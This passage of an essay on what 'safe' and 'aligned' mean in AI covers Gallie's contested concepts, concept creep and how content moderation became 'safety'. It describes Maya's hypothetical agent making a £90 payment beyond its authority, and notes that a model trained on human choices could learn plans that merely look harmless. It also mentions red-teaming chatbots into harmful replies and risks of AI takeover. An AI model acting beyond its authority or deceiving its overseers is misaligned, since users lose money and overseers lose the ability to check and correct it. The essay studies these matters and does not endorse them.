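Sorting datasets in this way reveals mismatches between how some are described and what they contain. The description of a Stanford dataset presents Reddit upvotes as a sign of helpfulness, though nobody asked Reddit's users to vote for what was helpful, and they may well have upvoted comments for being funny. Wu and colleagues said they were measuring the quality of summaries, but they instructed annotators to prefer the present tense. Liu and colleagues asked annotators how far an edit had improved a response's "alignment with human values", which left each annotator to define alignment.

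The framework describes how people use the word but does not prescribe a better use. Kirk and colleagues say explicitly that they do not consider any of the four combinations better than the others, and ask only that developers report which one they used. This would still be an improvement, because a critic can investigate the claim "aligned with what our contractors considered harmless" but not "aligned with human values". But a company could put the first phrase in a technical appendix and the second in its advertisements. The framework also describes data rather than the finished model's behaviour, so knowing that annotators used their own idea of "helpful" would not tell Maya whether her agent should have paid.

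### What laboratories report as alignment

Laboratories have meanwhile settled on a narrower use of "alignment" in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the 2026 cards, alignment findings concern deception and whether a model stays within its authorised scope. Kirk and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic that describes a much more ambitious goal, an assistant "aligned with human values".

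| | What is aligned | With what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The AI's motives | What its operator wants | He does not say, though the operator's wishes are the standard |
| Gabriel and Keeling | The AI's treatment of everyone it affects | Principles from a fair process | The public, through that process |
| Tan and colleagues | The AI's conduct in its role | Standards for that role | Everyone with a stake in the role |
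| Lange | The developer's choices | Duties to users | Whoever applies fiduciary standards |
| System cards in 2026 | The model's conduct in tests | Honesty and the limits of its authority | The laboratory that publishes the card |

The laboratories' use of "alignment" has the advantage that testers can compare what a model did with what it had permission to do, without needing a theory of well-being or a public vote. But a model can be honest and obedient and still do wrong. If a landlord authorises an agent to reject every applicant with a foreign name, and the agent does so and reports it accurately, a tester who looked only for deception and unauthorised actions would find no problem. Christiano's definition would also count the agent as aligned with the landlord. Gabriel and Keeling could call it misaligned because it favours the landlord unfairly, and Tan and colleagues could call it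 misaligned because a good assistant refuses to harm others.

Maya's agent is the reverse case. It told her the truth, helped her and harmed nobody, but it went beyond its authority. A tester would record an alignment failure even though Maya is pleased, because a laboratory has to judge how the agent will behave with everyone who uses it. If a million people gave it similar tasks and it guessed their wishes correctly 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 of them would find a payment they did not want, and some might have needed the money for rent.

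This is a good reason for agents to ask first, even if every one of them is trying to do what its user wants. Agents still need judgement, because users rarely list everything an agent may do. Maya's case is fairly easy because she said she wanted to see the form before the agent sent it. If she had only said "sort out my passport before the 14th", she and the tester might have disagreed about whether she had authorised the £90.

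## Whether "safe" is an essentially contested concept

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that using certain concepts properly inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper use. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. No argument can settle these disputes, but he thought they were genuine, because each side can have respectable reasons and evidence. People may have proposed so many meanings for "safe" and "aligned" because these concepts are of the same kind, or because nobody has found the right meanings yet.

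If "safe" belongs on this list, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition will not end the argument about AI safety, however good it is.

### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie begins with an imaginary sport, a bit like skittles, that has no scores or judges. The teams play continuously, and the one with the largest and loudest group of supporters counts as the current champion. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each group of supporters insists that its own team is the true champion because it plays the game best. Their disagreement need not come from confusion, since all the teams learned the game from the same earlier team but admired different things in its play.

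He then gives seven conditions for a concept of this kind. The table lists them in plain words and shows how he applies them to democracy.

| Condition | Democracy |
|---|---|
| 1. The word praises an achievement | Efficiency and security aside, the main question about a major policy is whether it is democratic |
| 2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Citizens can remove a government, anyone can rise to lead, and people take part in political life |
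| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Western countries usually put elections first, but others may put equality or participation first |
| 4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict | People raise or lower their democratic targets as circumstances alter |
| 5. Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria | People use the word both to attack and to defend |
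| 6. All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar, from which their uses derive | There is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many movements claim to draw on the French Revolution |
| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement as well as possible | Gallie leaves this open, because the competition may inflame conflicts instead |

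Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. He added the other two because a muddled word could also meet the first five, and he needed a reason for people to keep arguing over a word instead of dropping it.

### The conditions that "safe" meets most easily

"Safe" is a word of praise, which is why the novelist resents the moderator's use of it. It also covers several things at once. A safe chatbot might refuse to write abuse, keep its users' secrets, resist attackers and stay under its operators' control.

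People who rank harms differently can disagree about which system is safer even when they agree on the evidence. Suppose chatbot A writes abuse in one of every 100 attempts to elicit it and gives usable help with a weapon in one of every 100,000. For chatbot B, the rates are one in 10,000 for abuse and one in 1,000 for weapons help. A moderator concerned mainly with abuse could reasonably call B safer, while a researcher concerned mainly with weapons could reasonably call A safer.

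The concept is also open to change. When chatbots only produced text, few people would have thought to specify that a safe one doesn't delete its owner's backups. Nobody can list everything that "safe" will have to cover as AI systems gain new abilities.

The fifth condition is harder to judge, though people do use the word to attack and defend. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) takes this as a challenge to the summit's focus on existential risk, which raises the question of whose safety people are talking about. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) similarly objects that limiting "safety" to extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the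 people it affects.

But the condition also requires each side to appreciate the other's criteria. Someone who tests image classifiers on blurred photographs may not know that anyone disputes the word, and most papers on AI ethics never refer to AI safety research. So the condition holds for the people who argue about "safe" but not for many who simply use it. This may not matter much. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, thinks that a concept can be of Gallie's kind even if its users do not know they have rivals, though in practice rivals nearly always appear.

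### Looking for an original exemplar

Without an exemplar, a critic could say that the speed team and the direction team are playing different games and only think they are competing. Evnine therefore considers the sixth condition central to Gallie's theory. His example is the Christian right and the Christian left in the United States, which each claim to be the true heirs of a tradition that includes the Bible and the life of Jesus. They can't take two new names and part ways, because they are fighting over "who gets to keep the family silver".

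The safety of aircraft and medicines is one possible exemplar for AI. Kasirzadeh appeals to this tradition, and Wang says the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights draws on conventional safety science. But someone who fears extinction need not accept the tradition's authority, because it relies on learning from accidents. Wang traces worries about existential risk to a different source, early cybernetics, which studied how systems respond to feedback. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, one of its founders, warned that as machines became more capable, they might come to dominate people.

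Cybernetics is a promising candidate, because people with a very different view of safety also claim it. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt that engineers can work out what is safe by having a machine learn people's preferences. They want developers to keep asking the people a system affects and to change the system in response, and they present this as a return to the cybernetic idea of feedback. So one group that draws on cybernetics stresses Wiener's warning and another stresses feedback, much as Gallie's teams admired speed or direction. However, the head of moderation has probably never read Wiener, and would have no reason to change her policy if she learned that it departed from his ideas.

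Gallie requires all sides to accept the same exemplar, and the name "AI safety" comes closer to meeting this condition than the word "safe" does. The name brings with it institutes, grants and a respectable reputation. When Alondra Nelson and Albergotti disagree about whether it was always broad, they seem to be disputing who has the better claim to these. But they don't agree on the original exemplar, so the name doesn't fully meet the condition.

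Philosophers have also questioned whether an exemplar can play the role Gallie gave it. Pennanen (2021) reports several of their objections in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a long study of Gallie's theory and its critics. Ernest Gellner argued that people choose exemplars to fit an ideal they already hold. This seems true of AI, since someone who thinks of safety as low accident rates would point to aircraft, while someone who thinks of it as keeping control would point to Wiener. Mark Criley observed that a single exemplar can serve several concepts. A well-run airline is a model of low risk, reliability and good regulation, so two people who admire it may have different concepts in mind.

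Jeremy Waldron offers a looser alternative. He thinks the agreed cases that an argument builds on can emerge during the argument and need not exist at the start. AI has some agreed cases. The moderator, the researcher and probably the novelist would all call a chatbot unsafe if it readily gave a stranger a working recipe for a nerve agent. Such agreement is enough for a discussion, but it is a much weaker requirement than Gallie's.

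### Whether the competition does any good

Gallie's seventh condition is about the effects of the dispute. He suggests that the speed team would never have bowled so fast if it had not been trying to win supporters from the direction team. Such competition doesn't show that any team is right, but it can justify all of them in continuing to fight for the title.

Something similar may have happened in AI safety. If Krueger is right that people worried about extinction adopted the word "safety" partly to gain respectability, they had a reason to describe their concerns as problems that ordinary engineers could test, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did. Criticism from the other direction can also help, as when Weidinger and colleagues reported that making language models less toxic can make them more biased.

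Neither example needed a dispute over the word. Weidinger and colleagues could have reported their result without calling it safety research, and people can compete for grants under separate names. Gallie's condition is met only if the dispute over "safe" itself has improved something. Perhaps it has, since someone defending a narrow definition must explain why she leaves out discrimination, and may notice a danger she had overlooked. But nobody has compared this with what would have happened if the two groups had used different words from the start.

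Gallie also warns that the competition could frustrate the activity it is supposed to improve, or cause "savage political cleavages" between rival supporters. Bristow and colleagues fear that party politics could similarly take over the debate about AI and leave regulation deadlocked. The competition is probably more useful among researchers, who can answer an objection with an experiment, than among politicians, who may gain more from prolonging the dispute.

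On a strict reading of Gallie's conditions, "safe" does not qualify, because it has no exemplar that all sides accept and the benefits of the contest are unproven. But Gallie admits that none of his own examples fits the conditions precisely, and that art has several independent traditions instead of a single exemplar. If art still qualifies, "safe" is at least a borderline case.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

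In *When I say essentially contested concept*, a short article for medical educators, Bowker (2026) observes that people tend to treat disagreement over a concept as a problem that sharper definitions or better data can solve. This approach is right for many disputes about AI.

Some disputes about safety come from ambiguity, where one word has two meanings. Two engineers may disagree about whether a chatbot is safe only because one uses "chatbot" to mean the product and the other uses it to mean the model. Their disagreement ends once they notice this.

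Using separate terms would not satisfy the moderator and the researcher. They could call their two qualities "civility" and "controllability" and agree on how much of each a chatbot has, but they would still disagree about which one the company's safety budget should pay for. Their conflict is real, but it does not show that they share a contested concept, because they may just want the same money for different things.

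A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary. If you take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. "Safe" is vague in the same way. A face-recognition system that wrongly matches one person in a million may be safe enough, and one that wrongly matches every second person is not, but it is hard to believe that one extra mistake in between makes the difference.

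Dobbe and colleagues describe three accounts of where vagueness comes from. According to epistemicism, a vague term has an exact boundary but we do not know where it is, and more information might help us find it. They connect this view with researchers who hope to learn people's true preferences from their behaviour. According to ontic incomparabilism, the world contains no such boundary, and no finite description can capture everything people value. They associate this view with critics who reject certain systems outright, for example by comparing facial recognition to plutonium. According to semantic indeterminism, a community draws the boundary by agreeing on how to use a word, so two communities can draw it in different places without either being wrong. They find this view in work on measuring whether a system treats different groups fairly, which has produced many definitions of fairness.

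These pairings of theories with research communities are loose. A company can train its model on people's preferences because this works well, without believing in a hidden boundary. But the choice of theory affects what a dispute about safety is like. If epistemicism is true, either the moderator or the researcher may be right about a borderline chatbot, even though neither can prove it. If semantic indeterminism is true, each may be right within her own community, and they run into conflict when they have to write one policy for both communities.

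Dobbe and colleagues think that none of the three is enough. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". The choice between them can matter a great deal, but measurement can't settle it. Chang was writing about one person's choices. Dobbe and colleagues treat a choice as political when it affects many people with different interests and amounts of power, and they want those people to have ways to object before and after a system comes into use.

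An earlier paper with the same title, by Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2019), describes a real case. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to search a collection of public arrest photographs for members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched some members, and a disproportionate share of them, 40 per cent, were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that police should not use the system. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a risky task.

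The threshold is vague, because no particular percentage is obviously the safe one. But Amazon and the ACLU disagreed over how to judge the system, not over a borderline percentage. Amazon judged it by how the company tells customers to use it, and the ACLU by what might happen to people if a police force used it differently. Agreeing on a number would not have settled which of these matters for safety. Dobbe and colleagues call the whole problem vagueness, but this part is much closer to Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept.

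Gallie accepts that essentially contested concepts are ambiguous at first and persistently vague. They differ from other ambiguous or vague concepts because people keep disputing them even after someone has pointed out the ambiguity and vagueness.

### Disagreement about facts

People may also disagree about what is safe because they expect different things to happen. Bristow and colleagues argue that the conflict between an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp is largely a caricature, but that one real difference is how likely each thinks uncontrollable AI is. People in the ethics camp tend to think the chance of it in the foreseeable future is negligible, while those in the alignment camp generally expect that it will eventually be possible to build such systems.

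Different estimates of risk could explain many of the other disagreements. Two people with the same idea of safety could reasonably disagree about whether to put the danger of losing control of AI first, if one thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20 years and the other thinks the chance is one in a million. If new evidence brought their estimates together, their dispute about the word could disappear, which should not happen with an essentially contested concept.

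Bristow and colleagues suggest that the disagreement would not disappear completely, because the groups also have different values. The alignment researchers mostly want to protect the largest number of people, including future generations. The ethics researchers give more weight to people who already bear most of society's burdens. Suppose both groups agree that one project would slightly reduce a small risk to everybody, and that another would certainly stop a welfare system from wrongly cutting off 5,000 poor families. They could still choose different projects.

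To test whether a dispute about "safe" is essentially contested, we can ask whether each side would still disagree if the other's forecasts were correct. If the researcher would then happily move to the bias team, she disagreed with the team about what will happen, not about what "safe" means.

### Safety as a boundary object

Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", which lets different communities work together from a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. Loggers and birdwatchers, for example, can use the same forest map to plan a path together, even though they look for different things on it. A boundary object can have a definite meaning for each group, unlike an empty signifier.

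His main example compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as keeping the risks of using a system under ordinary conditions within an acceptable limit. It counts discrimination as one of those risks, and recommends independent audits and narrow limits on data use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about stopping certain models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage, including through deliberate misuse.

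Wang points out that a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. A tenant-screening program that unfairly rejects Black applicants but could not cause a disaster would violate the Blueprint's principle of safety but fall outside SB 1047. A powerful general model might satisfy the Blueprint by treating all its ordinary users fairly, yet still be able to help a malicious user shut down a power grid, which is the kind of harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

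President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how a boundary object can be useful. It grouped civil rights, job losses, biosecurity and foreign companies' training of AI models under one heading that included the word "safe". Supporters of each part could back the order without agreeing on what "safe" meant.

Wang thinks that seeing safety as a boundary object makes it easier to contest. But a boundary object works best when nobody presses for its exact meaning, whereas people constantly argue over the meaning of an essentially contested concept. "Safe" can be both at different stages. The people who draft an executive order may be glad to leave the word vague, and the officials who allocate the funding will then argue about what it means.

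Cooperation of this sort can also hide a tradeoff. Wang gives the example of American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which are mostly about competition between the two countries. People who fear extinction can support the controls as a safety measure because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. But the controls may increase tension with China and so make a catastrophe more likely. As long as everyone calls the controls a safety measure, people have less reason to ask whether the benefit is worth the risk.

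### Doubts about Gallie's theory, and the case of aviation

Pennanen concludes that attempts to show that essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed. The long dispute over democracy, for example, does not prove that the dispute must continue forever or that the concept itself sustains it. He finds that none of Gallie's conditions, alone or in any clear combination, guarantees an endless dispute.

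Aviation safety supports him. Calling an airline "safe" praises it, just as calling a chatbot "safe" does, and an airline's safety has several parts that people can rank differently. Suppose two airlines have each had one fatal crash, the first in a million flights of 500 kilometres and the second in half a million flights of 5,000 kilometres. Per flight, the second is twice as dangerous. Per kilometre, the first is five times as dangerous. New aircraft also change what safety requires. So aviation safety meets Gallie's first four conditions fairly well, yet there is no major dispute over what "safe" means. Statisticians can report both rates, and regulators can approve an aircraft against written limits on serious failures.

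There are several likely reasons for this. Everyone agrees on what an airliner is for and that a crash is a disaster. Crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can usually find out what caused them. People also have separate words for most other complaints about flying. Someone who thinks the noise from a flight path is ruining her health will probably complain about noise, not flight safety, and officials treat hijacking as a security matter. Where a limit is needed, an aviation authority has the power to set one.

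*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety depends on context, and that there is no standard way to assess "general" safety because the evaluation would become intractable. For defence systems, by contrast, it says the armed forces have well-established standards. This suggests that the dispute over "safe" depends on the kind of system and not just on the word. A hospital could call a scan-reading program safe in much the same sense that an airline calls an aircraft safe, but that sense is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

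Pennanen also objects that Gallie seems to assume everyone agrees on the parts of the achievement and disagrees only about how to rank them. Gallie's bowlers all accept that speed, direction, height, swerve and spin matter to some extent. But the researcher thinks insults have nothing to do with safety, so she isn't just ranking their absence below the absence of bioweapons. A theory that covers only disagreements about ranking would leave out much of the dispute about AI.

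Pennanen keeps part of Gallie's account. He argues that a concept becomes contested when people use it to press rival solutions to an important human problem that they all acknowledge. Its structure alone does not make it essentially contested. People may even start with different concepts, as long as they agree to treat each other's uses as relevant to the same decision. The dispute is then partly about which concept to form.

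This describes the chatbot case better than Gallie's own version does. Suppose the moderator and the researcher both sit on a committee that decides whether the company may release a new model. They only have to accept that the committee must give one answer and that each of them is entitled to be heard. Their concepts of safety don't need a common ancestor, and they don't need to agree on a list of what safety includes. The disadvantage is that essential contestedness becomes much less special, since almost any word of praise, or even an aviation term, could become contested if enough depended on it.

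### Whether a definition can still succeed

Gallie says philosophers can respond to a contested concept by claiming to have discovered a meaning everyone should accept, proposing one for people to adopt, or explaining why the dispute has to continue. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a meaning.

If Gallie's theory applies, their proposal cannot settle the dispute. Someone who cares more about preventing extinction, or about legitimate government, can understand all the reasons for it and still prefer another definition. Their definition would be one more competing view, but it could still be a good or bad one, and Gallie insists that people can change sides for good reasons even when no principle would convince everyone.

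He explains this with a supporter who is already wavering. A brilliant performance by another team makes her see more clearly what she valued in the game, and she changes sides. The same performance only worries the more loyal supporters of her old team, and those further away merely take notice. Similarly, a funder of catastrophe research who already doubts her narrow definition might adopt the broad one after learning that a method for making models less toxic has made them more biased. A more committed colleague might just as sensibly keep the narrow definition but pay for a test of bias.

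A definition can also work fully for a limited purpose. A hospital contract can state how many missed bleeds a year count as safe, and both parties can then check whether the system complies. They do not need a philosopher, or a campaigner who wants a stricter limit, to agree. Gallie's theory is a problem only for the claim that such a definition is correct for everybody.

The theory also does not imply that every use of "safe" is equally good. A company could not defend a chatbot that gives out recipes for nerve agents by saying that safety is a contested idea, because no one in the dispute defends calling such a chatbot safe.

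Gallie hoped that recognising a concept as essentially contested would improve the arguments about it. People who expect to have permanent opponents might treat them as a lasting source of useful criticism instead of as fools. He also warned that people who give up hope of persuading their opponents may decide to get rid of them. In a dispute about AI safety, this could mean putting less effort into arguing and more into gaining control of a research institute's budget. Gallie replied that anyone who reasons only when he expects to win outright was never very reasonable. This is true, but it would not protect people at the institute from losing their jobs.

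### One concept and several conceptions

Bristow and colleagues take a middle position. They use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and its conceptions to argue that people can share a concept of AI safety even though their conceptions of it differ.

Bristow and colleagues use the distinction to answer critics who say that the alignment camp's work rests on a group of objectionable ideologies, which give the creation of artificial general intelligence a grand role in human history. They reply that these ideas belong to one conception of AI safety. A critic can reject them and still think that losing control of a powerful system would be a disaster, just as someone can reject the divine right of kings without rejecting government. People can then compare conceptions on their merits and develop better ones without having to decide whether the whole subject is morally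 tainted.

This is less demanding than Gallie's theory because it doesn't require an original exemplar or predict that the dispute will last forever. On this account, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would be offering a conception that others can adopt or improve.

However, "safe" can be essentially contested only if the two camps share a concept, and Bristow and colleagues say little about what that concept is. They once write of "the concept of AI safety (or responsible AI more broadly)", although Andrew Ng wants "responsible AI" to replace "AI safety". They do show that both camps want robust regulation, think that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough, and worry that design flaws built in today will be hard to reverse later. But people can support the same policies for different reasons, as Wang's boundary object allows, so this agreement does not prove that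 the camps share one concept of safety.

Even if the moderator and the researcher share the idea of freedom from unacceptable harm, their committee could not use that idea alone to decide whether to release chatbot A, which is ruder, or chatbot B, which is more likely to help with a weapon. They would also have to say how many insults are as bad as one usable answer about a weapon, and the novelist might reasonably ask why insults count at all.

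## How safety came to include content moderation

Insults count as a safety problem partly because the people who built early chatbots borrowed data and methods from websites that moderate comments, and called the result "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe a similar but broader change, arguing that the meaning of "safety" has gradually expanded from injuries and damaged property to a much wider range of harms, some of them milder.

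### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" to describe the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of cases and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. It later crept horizontally to include adults at work, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted someone equally powerful. Later researchers extended the theory to desirable things that protect people from harm, such as care and safety.

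Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has gradually broadened, and they take as their baseline the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars and control systems. Under that definition, only harm to human health, property or the environment can make a system unsafe. Harm to health includes death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma, but not a bad mood. They chose this definition because much research on AI safety borrows the discipline's methods, industry standards already use the definition, and specialists broadly agree on what it means.

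Fearnley and Habli cite two additions, systemic injustice and existential risk, as evidence of horizontal creep. A discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and labour market disruption among the societal harms to consider when assessing whether AI is safe. The European Network for AI Safety describes its subject as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. Fearnley and Habli regard existential risk as a new kind of harm, not just a larger number of deaths, because it includes humanity losing the ability to shape its own future.

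Most of the evidence of vertical creep concerns mental wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety tests for language models should assess the models' effects on mental health. Zeng and colleagues wanted safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) to include offensive language, hate speech and sexual content. Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable people explains some of this change. A conversation that most adults would find mildly unpleasant could seriously harm someone with depression.

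Counting the chatbot's insult as a safety problem can be either kind of creep. It is vertical creep if the concern is that the insult upsets the reader, which is a milder harm, and horizontal creep if the concern is that it demeans a whole group of people, which is an injustice.

Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning has two benefits. A team that looks for many kinds of harm can learn how they interact, and may find causes that a check of the data and the model's design would miss. And once "safe" can refer to many harms, a developer writing a safety case has to specify which ones it covers and who would bear the remaining risk. The drawbacks are quarrels within the field and an overloaded word, as Tasioulas and Albergotti complain. Some researchers also want to make AI safe without being associated with effective altruism and other movements that stress existential risk.

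The wider meaning of "safety" helps safety cases only if somebody has to write one. A company that supplies software to hospitals may have to, but a chatbot company that calls its product "safe" in an announcement does not, so the wider meaning makes its claim vaguer.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress or regress, which is reasonable in a history of usage. They think a concept covering everything would be useless in practice and a very narrow one would miss real harms, so they ask people to state which conception they are using.

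### Three possible starting points

Fearnley and Habli take their starting point from engineers who worked on machines such as cars and power stations. Their evidence of change comes mainly from governments, AI researchers and campaigners writing between 2020 and 2025. These are largely different people, so the comparison might show only that a second group took up the same word for something else. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are tracking a change of context as well as a change over time.

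The choice of starting point matters most for existential risk. Lin and colleagues write that from the mid-2000s, concern about hypothetical superintelligent systems did much to shape the early field, which aimed to keep such systems beneficial and controllable. If the history of "AI safety" starts there, existential risk was an original concern rather than a late addition, and the term then spread to cover car crashes, unfair loans and rude chatbots.

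Ahmed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Fearnley and Habli, who complain that safety has expanded, cite this as evidence because safety engineers did not traditionally deal with such events. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as evidence for the opposite complaint, that many people define AI safety too narrowly.

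Alondra Nelson gave Albergotti another version of the history. She said academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would involve, and "trust and safety" teams at technology companies then built on their work. These teams deal with abuse of a company's services, and much of their work is deciding what users may post, so if Nelson is right, content moderators helped found AI safety.

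| Where the history starts | Existential risk | Biased loan decisions | An insulting chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety science | A later addition | A later addition | A later addition |
| Early worries about superintelligence | Central from the start | A later addition | A later addition |
| Nelson's researchers and trust and safety teams | The focus of a later attempt to narrow the field | Included from the start | Probably included from the start |

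Each version may be accurate about a different group. In the first two, insults came later. Nelson's version differs, but her comment to Albergotti includes no dates or documents showing when trust and safety teams began calling their work AI safety.

No published study seems to have measured how the use of "safety" in AI has changed. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) describes a method that could help, which is to list, for each year, the words used in the contexts most similar to those of a given word. The list for "collaboration" included "infrastructure" and "standards" in 2008, but "social", "interactions" and "facebook" in 2014. A similar list for "safety" might show "crash" and "hazard" giving way to "toxicity" and "refusal".

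Such a study would have to separate papers about chatbots from papers about self-driving cars, or a boom in chatbot research could look like a change in the meaning of "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted the topics of safety papers, which is a different task. For now, the best evidence of how "safety" came to include content moderation is what chatbot developers wrote about their own work.

### From abusive comments to safe chatbots

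Researchers were training software to recognise abuse before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 Wulczyn and colleagues published a dataset for detecting personal attacks that people wrote to each other online. It became known as Wikipedia Toxic Comments and contains about 150,000 examples.

Three years later at Facebook, Xu, Ju and colleagues used it to train "safety classifiers", programs that label a message as safe or unsafe (*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, 2020). They worried that a chatbot that learned from human conversations, many of them from Reddit, would copy people's insults and prejudices. In one version of their system, the classifier, which they called a "safety layer", checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it labeled either unsafe, the chatbot said that it was not sure what to say, or changed the subject.

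They also tried to clean the training data. In one experiment, if the classifier flagged more than 12 per cent of a person's posts, they removed everything that person had written, much as a forum bans a repeat offender. In another, they changed the training examples so that the chatbot would learn to give safe replies by itself. This had an advantage over a separate safety layer, which anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove.

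Xu and colleagues looked for weaknesses by asking workers to provoke several chatbots into unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe and, for unsafe ones, estimated how much of the population would agree. The 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

In their table of results, Xu and colleagues use two categories, "safe" and "offensive", as though these were opposites. By this measure, a chatbot that answered everything with "I don't know how to respond" would be perfectly safe, though they recognise that nobody would enjoy talking to it.

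Two of the paper's four general strategies for safety addressed something other than abuse: avoiding sensitive subjects such as politics and religion, and making the chatbot's language gender-neutral. The paper was not the first to use "safety" this way, since it calls a separate classifier a "classic way to ensure safety" in such systems.

Google also counted some false statements as unsafe. For *LaMDA* (2022), a family of language models for conversation, workers labelled 48,348 replies and judged 41,810 of them safe. The other 6,538 received 5,570 labels for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, so some replies must have had more than one fault.

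*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, used at the AI company Anthropic, that makes people's judgements part of the training.

1. A worker tried to make the model do something harmful, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or provoking it into toxic language.
2. The model produced two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one.
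3. A second model, called a preference model, learned from many such choices to predict which replies people would consider harmful.
4. The chatbot practised on more conversations and earned a higher reward for replies that the preference model rated as less harmful.

Workers made a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, in which they chose the better reply.

Bai and colleagues wanted to test the training method, so they left "harmless" undefined and mostly let the workers interpret it as they saw fit. The same dataset included both abusive language and help with a robbery, and a single score had to represent how bad each was. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human judgements of helpfulness but used an AI to judge harmlessness by a set of written principles. This gave whoever wrote the principles more influence over what "harmless" meant.

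These projects also shared data and a researcher. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on the provoked conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, and Xu and colleagues had started with a dataset for detecting abusive comments. Bai and colleagues also called their method "alignment training", so methods for preventing toxic language became part of alignment as well as safety. Dario Amodei, a member of their team, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The team's review of earlier research cites that paper as a general proposal for AI safety, just after discussing toxicity, bias and leaks of personal information.

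By 2024, some researchers were using "safety" for moderation alone. *AEGIS* (2024), which presents a dataset and models for checking a chatbot's inputs and outputs, states that "we use safety to indicate content safety". Its list of content risks goes beyond bad language to include criminal planning and high-risk decisions by governments. Like Matuschak's definition of alignment, this one is meant for a single document and shouldn't mislead anyone who reads it. But the dataset's name also includes "safety", and a developer who downloads the dataset may never see the definition.

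The use of "safety" to cover content moderation is now well established. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, discusses the moderation of a model's output under the heading "Safety". This covers outputs that breach privacy or use intellectual property without permission. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one participant expects "stronger default safety filters in mainstream models" to help reduce the spread of toxic content.

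The opinion study compares this moderation with moderation on online platforms, which the public generally supports, but warns that people may judge machine-written content differently. If a platform deletes the novelist's post, she loses an audience for something she has already written, whereas a chatbot that refuses her request denies her help with writing it, before anyone knows whether she would have published the insult or who would have read it.

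### Practice for more dangerous systems

The researcher might accept moderation as safety work if it taught people how to control more dangerous systems. Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a post from December 2022. Existing AI systems often do things their designers did not want, so researchers can test alignment techniques on them, and what they learn may help prevent an AI takeover. Christiano is particularly interested in making systems honest, because he expects this to become harder and more important once people can no longer check what the systems tell them.

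Bai and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two aims conflicted. A preference model trained mainly to recognise helpful replies did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa. Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially in bigger models. People who want a more powerful system to balance conflicting aims may face a similar problem, and it is better to encounter it first in a chatbot, where a failure might only produce offensive language.

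The solution is less certain to carry over. A worker who can easily recognize an abusive reply may not be able to tell that a long, technical plan will end badly, and a system that learns from her choices could learn to produce plans that merely look harmless to her.

Moderation may also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about future systems from it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert wrote that toxic and unsafe content had already led to deaths, and mentioned long-term effects on children and realistic pornography based on images of real people. Another thought that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Both could be right, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include moderation in either case.

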